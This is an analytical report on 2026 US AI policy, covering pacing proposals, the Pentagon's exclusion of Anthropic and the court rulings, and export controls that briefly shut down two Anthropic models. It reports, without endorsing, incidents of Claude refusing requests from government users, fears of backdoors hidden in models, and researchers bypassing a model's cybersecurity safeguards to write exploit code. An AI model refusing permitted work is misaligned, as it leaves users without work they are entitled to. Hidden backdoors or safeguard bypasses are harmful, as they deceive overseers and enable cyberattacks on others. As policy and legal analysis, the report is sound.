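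In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Established firms want the state to keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes for their products. They also lobby harder than the public, because each firm stands to gain a lot while each consumer loses only a little. In AI, the new competitors would be start-ups, and the obvious substitutes are open-weight models.

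Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly favours Sacks. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

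When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead" without asking anyone's permission. In his post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and that the risk of lawsuits already gave them a selfish reason to be careful. He also said that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The post gives no details of those ties, but if they are as close as he says, Amodei's plan to rely on outside evaluators has a serious weakness.

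Some people who want tougher regulation share part of this suspicion. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says many safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but he thinks the labs have a conflict of interest because cheaper rivals threaten their business, and he warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the American labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown usually threatens the leading company least.

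But von Thun and Sacks draw opposite conclusions. Von Thun points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run evaluations and report serious incidents. If the state can't check the labs' figures, it can pay for its own testers. CAISI's small budget suggests that this has not been a priority, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. Sacks's alternative, that the labs slow down on their own, would leave all the measuring to the companies he distrusts. The Accord has a milder form of the same weakness because the companies hire their own auditors.

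The proposals only partly resemble a plan to shut out competitors. Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers, whom costly rules usually hurt most. But a start-up that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic would probably cross the framework's thresholds and be covered. Tighter controls on chip exports would also hurt Chinese competitors.

Trump's own objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim of regulatory capture, because capture is supposed to benefit the leading companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", The Straits Times reported.

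### Promises to slow down and bargaining with China

A president who can speed up or slow down American AI has something to trade with Beijing. If Congress wrote Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days into law, the United States would have made that concession before any talks began. The president could not withdraw it unless Congress changed the law. Even a president who wanted both countries to slow down might prefer to save the concession for the negotiations.

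Officials have mostly made a simpler argument about China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks told CBS News, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei has not proposed pausing all development, but Sacks is probably right that China would not stop, since its government has rejected a slowdown. The government updated its AI safety framework on 14 September, but the new safeguards were not meant to hold back companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times.

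A 90-day wait could considerably shorten the American lead. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Ninety days is about three quarters of that gap. Each wait would shorten the lead by less than 90 days, however, because a lab could continue its research with older models in the meantime. Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models might also slow down if those models improved more slowly.

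Amodei would rely on tighter export controls to allow time for the delay. Congress could also let the president suspend the waiting period if China caught up or broke an agreement. American sanctions laws often contain similar waivers.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who is visibly bound by a commitment may get better terms, because the other side stops waiting for a concession. A law that kept the American limits in place only while China observed similar ones might work this way. But the US would need to know what Chinese labs were doing, and a secret training run is hard to detect. The incident hotline that Trump agreed on with Beijing avoids this problem because neither country has to slow down to use it.

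### Warnings that create pressure on the White House

A lab cannot order the president to regulate, but its head can publish a warning that frightens voters, and the president's opponents can then ask why he has done nothing. If he ignores the warning and an accident follows, he will find it hard to claim that nobody told him. If he acts, he has accepted a company's agenda and timing.

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, less than eight weeks before the midterm elections. The same day, the Democratic politician Rahm Emanuel used it to accuse Trump of having "nodded off". By Monday morning stocks were slipping at the prospect of a slower build-out, and Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). Sacks suggested the affair might be an "election-season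 psyop".

The labs had other reasons to speak, including the Hugging Face attack in July, though the suspicion about timing is understandable. Many voters were also worried about issues that were not the main focus of his essay. The Korea Times lists opposition to new data centres, fear of job losses and concern about children's education. The Democrats' victories in November therefore don't show that the labs' warnings decided those races.

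Michael's democratic argument does little to support the White House's position here. He defends elected government against private vetoes, but voters who demand safety rules are exercising the control he says he wants to protect. A lab's warning may be exaggerated or self-interested, but officials can answer it in public. If labs didn't give such warnings, they would be keeping quiet about dangers they believe in. Amodei told CBS News that for too long the industry had "lied to people" about the risks.

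If officials had the formal power to block dangerous models, the public could blame them for every one they let through. Sacks left the responsibility with the labs, saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also said it was up to the companies to ensure that their products were safe. This position is convenient for politicians, but it would be hard to maintain after a disaster that the labs had publicly asked for help in preventing.

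### Other explanations

If the administration mainly wants to protect its freedom to act, it would be expected to refuse binding rules, accept voluntary promises and restrict particular models when it sees fit. It has done all three. But other motives could also explain parts of this record, and some explain particular decisions better.

A simple dislike of regulation would explain why Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office and has since attacked state AI laws. It fits less well with the June ban, because a government with that motive would leave individual models alone. It also fits less well with his interest in public shareholdings, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis called a "head-scratcher", according to Semafor. The administration may dislike rules but make exceptions when it is alarmed. That would explain the June ban, since officials feared that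 users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards, but it fits the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic less well, because that dispute began over contract terms.

Lobbying by other technology firms would lead the government to block rules that well-connected companies oppose and to go easy on those companies. Musk and Zuckerberg phoned Trump before he withdrew a planned order in May, so they may well have influenced him. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismisses AI risks as overblown. On 14 September Trump phoned him live during a conference and called the warnings "a hoax". The two men agree, but the call doesn't show who persuaded whom. When Musk came out in favour of a slowdown that month, Trump did not change his position. Semafor reported that the administration also kept discussing public shareholdings in June, although executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted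 coldly. Lobbying probably affected some decisions without determining the general policy.

Personal hostility toward Anthropic helps to explain how the administration treated the company as a supplier, but it doesn't explain why the administration refuses to regulate the industry. The Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, and the California court found that the government had retaliated against the company. Trump also mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". But *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that the White House restricted OpenAI as well in June, although Altman had just praised Trump's order on model review. OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules in September was no more successful than Anthropic's.

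The wish to keep discretion explains more of the record, but Amodei's offer in November counts against it. He offered the government a new power to halt the training of models, which should have interested an administration that wanted as much control over the labs as possible. Trump may believe that he already has enough power, dislike the procedure that would come with the new one, or care more about growth and China than about control. Officials rarely admit that they want fewer limits on themselves, so their public statements can't settle the question.

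A bill in the new Congress could provide a better test if it let the president halt any model on national security grounds with almost no court review. A president who simply opposed regulation would still reject the bill, while one who mainly objected to procedure would have much less reason to.

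## Excluding a supplier: the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Supply-chain exclusion is the only government tool in this dispute that judges have examined at length. Congress created it to keep saboteurs out of government computers. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have been labeled a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Two courts considered much the same events and disagreed about whether the Pentagon was protecting itself from an unreliable product or retaliating against a critic.

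### From the contract to the ban

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had few doubts about Anthropic. Its counterintelligence agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The $200 million agreement came in July. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but were otherwise fairly loose. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

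The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email.

Amodei's reasons for keeping the limits were partly technical. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so a more reliable model might not have ended the dispute. Amodei offered several times to help the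 Pentagon move to another supplier.

By January the dispute was public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth ordered that the "any lawful use" clause be added to all the department's AI contracts. The two met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

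Trump announced the ban the next afternoon in a Truth Social post. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company would face civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for its accounting.

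Most of the paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The company received notice on 4 March. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, however, Anthropic (2026) said it received the determination under Section 4713 on 19 March. By then it had already sued. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September, and told officials to write the prohibition into contracts with defence companies.

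Meanwhile, Michael kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### What the Pentagon said it feared

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He thought the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations, and became hostile in the press.

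The "approval role" dated from a meeting in December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but for a commander it would have meant phoning a company in San Francisco during an operation.

Two incidents also came up in the litigation. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

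Evidence in the California case contradicted the fear of remote interference. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. This is conceivable, and tests might miss a well-hidden flaw. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

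### Two statutes and their requirements

Hegseth used two laws at once. According to Lawfare, Congress passed Section 3252 in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law, and the heads of other agencies can use it too. The table is based on the California judgment for Section 3252 and on the D.C. Circuit's opinion, available from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, for Section 4713.

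| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Harm in view | Spying on the system, or denying, disrupting or degrading its function | Spying on the product or its data, or denying, disrupting or manipulating its function |
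| Reach of the exclusion | National security systems and technology bought for them | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Steps beforehand | Consultation inside the Pentagon, and notice to Congress that discusses milder options | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay for an urgent national security reason |
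| Court | A federal district court, with possible limits on review | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Under Section 3252, a supplier has no right to a hearing before it is excluded, probably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign. The safeguards are internal. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and the secretary must explain in the report to Congress why no milder measure would be enough.

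Section 3252 also restricts court review when the government limits what it discloses about a decision. Lawfare suggests this restriction may protect only the choice to withhold information, so judges could still review the exclusion itself. The question mattered little here because the government filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a supplier's private business with other companies. The government also had ordinary ways to stop buying Claude. It could let a contract lapse, choose another supplier, or suspend or debar Anthropic under the usual procurement rules, which give a contractor notice and a chance to respond.

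### An open refusal under each law

Suppose a company trains its model to refuse to select human targets. It tells the Pentagon about the refusal before the sale and never changes the model afterwards.

Under Section 3252, the Pentagon would have to show that the company might act as an adversary, which is difficult if the company is a domestic firm negotiating openly. The Pentagon would also have to treat the company's refusal as sabotage or subversion. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, read those words as referring to covert acts and hacks. A buyer who knows about a refusal in advance can plan around it or buy something else, so the law would not cover the company.

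Under Section 4713, "any person" can pose the risk, so the Pentagon can make its case without showing that the company is an adversary. It has to show that the company might "manipulate the design" of a product to deny or disrupt its function. Read literally, this language fits Anthropic's case, because training determines how a model behaves and the refusal denies the military a use it wants. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted an argument of this kind.

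There are reasonable arguments against the literal reading. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious changes, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. It's also odd to say that a company disrupts a function its product never had. Read literally, the definition could cover a model that refuses to help make nerve gas. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the agency makes these findings itself, and courts review them leniently.

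The outcome would be less clear if the company banned target selection only in the contract and did not train its model to refuse it, because a contract clause does not alter a product's design. Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon were clauses of this kind. The D.C. Circuit's majority avoided this difficulty by considering Anthropic's general practice of training restrictions into Claude, and occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users.

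### Judge Lin's judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was the easiest part to decide, because the government conceded that he had no legal power to impose it.

Lin found that the designation violated both the substantive and the procedural requirements of Section 3252. Anthropic had taken a stubborn position on a contract, but nothing suggested that it would turn to sabotage. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure was available, but the record contained no sign that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and omitted the discussion of alternatives that Congress requires. Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign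 that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext, partly because Hegseth announced the result before Michael wrote the analysis.

On the First Amendment, Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech had been a substantial motive for the government's actions. If so, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive. She relied on statements by Hegseth, who had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, who had listed its hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had become unacceptable. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

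The government normally has more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this leniency did not apply because a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by private firms went far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

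Anthropic also won on due process. The Constitution protects a company when the government both damages its reputation and removes a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Lin saw no emergency that excused the lack of warning. She reasoned that, with notice, Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could access a deployed model. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in which the court said the government should have warned Hesai before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

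Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers by giving an order that neither Congress nor the Constitution authorised, because the company had mentioned several procurement statutes without showing that he clearly exceeded his authority. Four bodies, including the Federal Reserve and the Social Security Administration, dropped out because they had done nothing to carry out the ban. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, defeated a claim about unauthorised sanctions because their actions were not final.

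Lin cancelled the designation and the boycott and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier in the ordinary way, as she had in her *Preliminary Injunction Order* of March.

Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, disputed Lin's judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable complaint about relying on Claude, but it's less persuasive as a defence of what Hegseth did, because the Pentagon could have ended its reliance without calling the company an adversary or telling other firms to shun it.

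### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the judges in the Washington case refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to Anthropic against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

Outside groups filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic, including employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, and 149 former judges. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

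At the hearing in May, two Trump appointees raised concerns about Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government argued that Anthropic could cut off its service over its "ideological" views. At the same time, officials were trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, the company's newest model, against cyber threats (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

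The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined it to the first.

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote in the opinion, held by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users more than once. The Pentagon was also unsure that the model would do what it needed, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority considered it Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

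Katsas gave these incidents more weight than Lin did. Lin thought the public health agency had met refusals because it used the wrong version of Claude, and she regarded the question about the military operation as a remark that led to nothing. Katsas could count such incidents as evidence without finding that Anthropic meant any harm, because he was concerned with whether the Pentagon could reasonably expect trouble.

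On due process, Katsas held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, given its reasons and then allowed the company a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 permits notice after the event when the need is urgent. Still, Anthropic received the determination 16 days after Hegseth signed it, and it's hard to see why the Pentagon could not have explained its concerns during three months of negotiations.

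Henderson dissented over the definition of a "supply chain risk". At the hearing, she had already said she could see no evidence "of maliciousness" by Anthropic. Without malice, the Pentagon has to rely on the broad phrase "otherwise manipulate", and the majority allowed it to.

### Punishment for speech or refusal of a term

Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. In their April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the same three judges had already linked the decision to the company's refusal. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to these measures. Katsas and Lin disagreed partly because they had different cases before them.

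The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under Section 4713, which by itself looks fairly close to a purchasing decision. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which contained the angriest language and affected agencies that do no military work. Officials could not defend the boycott in law, and the most obvious explanation for it is a wish to punish Anthropic.

The judges also focused on different speech. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. This is plausible, since the company had supported regulation for years while it was receiving security clearances. Lin was concerned with Anthropic's more recent public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. The government might have tolerated the company's views on regulation and still punished it for embarrassing Hegseth.

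This does not fully resolve the conflict. Hegseth imposed the Section 3252 and Section 4713 exclusions on the same day and over the same dispute, so he is unlikely to have been retaliating under one law and making a prudent procurement decision under the other.

The evidence about Hegseth's motive is mixed. His ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas's view, because it tied the threat to the contract clause. Anthropic could presumably have escaped the ban by signing, whatever its chief executive had said in the press. But the government later undercut this view by telling Lin's court that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic.

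Michael's memo mentions both the contract terms and the press, so it also doesn't show which of them led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. A comparison with a supplier that refused the same clause without publicizing it would help, but there has been no such case.

Judicial deference to the executive probably decided the outcome. Just Security contrasts two Supreme Court decisions from Trump's first term. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the court accepted his security reasons for a travel ban despite his remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Neither decision settles what judges should do when an agency gives a national security reason for a sanction and the record suggests that it is a pretext. The D.C. Circuit's majority in effect leaned towards *Hawaii*, while Lin relied on the census case.

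Lin's account is more convincing for the measures as a whole. For the Section 4713 exclusion alone, the majority's account is at least possible, since a military that cannot be sure what a model will refuse has a legitimate reason not to depend on it. But that reason supports not buying Claude more strongly than it supports declaring Claude a security risk.

### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. The Pentagon agreement could account for only a small part of the expected loss.

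Some early evidence suggests that the label frightened customers whom the exclusion didn't legally cover. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The figures in billions are forecasts that Anthropic's executives made for a lawsuit. They assume that the whole ban would last, but Lin suspended the boycott on 26 March, after less than a month. The government pointed to reports of growing revenue in April and June as proof that the company had suffered little. Lin replied that growth under her injunction did not show what would have happened without it. The size of Anthropic's November listing suggests that investors did not regard the remaining exclusion as crippling.

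Excluding Anthropic also hurt other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some had to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. They also feared similar treatment. The exclusion did not get the Pentagon the unrestricted Claude it had asked for. But a supplier with less money might well have accepted the Pentagon's clause rather than spend six months in court, so the threat of exclusion is probably more useful to the government than exclusion itself.

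### Where the ban stands

| Measure | Whom it affects | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Anthropic's federal customers | Lin permanently barred agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Any company that works with the military | Lin cancelled it |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin cancelled it |
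| Section 4713 exclusion | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The exclusion under Section 4713 has applied throughout because the D.C. Circuit never suspended it. Lin could not rule on it because Congress lets only that court hear challenges under Section 4713. Her judgment protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its sales to defence contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but it does not restore its business with the Pentagon.

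On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing *en banc*, by the full D.C. Circuit instead of a panel of three. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Appeals courts grant few such requests, though a divided panel and a new question of law improve the odds a little. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

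The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court put the appeal on hold until the Washington case was over, and the appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would disagree about the same dispute, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

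The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives officials an incentive to use Section 4713 in future disputes. Its definition is wider, the only court that can hear challenges under it has already interpreted it broadly, and agencies outside the Pentagon can use it too. Any lab that trains its models to refuse a government task is now at some risk of exclusion, even if it announces the refusal in advance.

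## Deciding which models are released and to whom

Excluding Anthropic affected which models the Pentagon and its contractors could use. During the summer of 2026, the administration also gained a say over which models everyone else could use, although Congress had passed no law giving it that power. Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models. The Commerce Department then used export controls to take two models off the market, which gave every other lab a strong reason to cooperate with the review.

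### The withdrawn order and its replacement

At first, the White House only objected. Around the end of April, it told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials cited security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. By 2 June, Anthropic had added another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House may have dropped its objection by then, but it had not yet used any legal power to enforce it.

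Trump was due to sign an order on model testing on 21 May. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies for up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it at the last minute, and Trump called off the signing because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

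The order he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days and gave the Commerce Department a consulting role. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
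2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore cover the period before the first release to outside partners, and the public may have to wait considerably longer. The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was ordinary at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below it.

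A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order, which authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order's wording was meant to rule that out. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

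### How export law reaches a model

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can publish a rule that applies to everyone, or send one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. He relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

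Mayer Brown's lawyers said this was new in several ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. People who use a model over the internet don't receive its weights, and BIS had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national.

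The government has a reasonable policy answer to the second point. A foreign spy agency that can get a model to write attack code has little need for the weights, and BIS wrote its old opinions long before software could write such code. This is a good argument for Congress to extend the law, but weaker evidence that the law already reached that far.

Limits on foreigners stopped the domestic service because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". A Canadian using Claude in Chicago would therefore have needed a licence, as would a French engineer in Anthropic's own office. An internet address may show where a user is, but it does not show the user's citizenship.

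Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*) and had roughly 90 minutes to comply (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). In it, the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Wilful violations of export controls are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic switched off both models for all users. The short deadline mattered as much as the breadth of the order, because with a few weeks' notice Anthropic might have checked the citizenship of its business customers' staff and kept part of the American service running.

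### The June shutdown

Fable 5 was generally available, with safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 was limited to selected partners. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

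Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws without a bypass. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

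These objections are convincing about the flaws in the demonstration, but less so about what a better bypass might have unlocked in a stronger model. An official who had just heard about the problem could not know how far it went, which might justify a short suspension. It's harder to see why officials could not have given Anthropic their evidence in writing. The company had also spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government, but this cooperation had not protected it.

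Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he pointed to CAISI (now CAISSI) as the unit that makes such assessments. No other agencies had reviewed the decision. Kessler said none had to, because "is-informed" letters don't go through the ordinary licensing procedure, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part (S&P Global (2026)).

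Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked about this in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. They pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act has its own interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's explanation, which concerned is-informed letters in general, doesn't clearly answer their question, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging technology provision.

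Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models.

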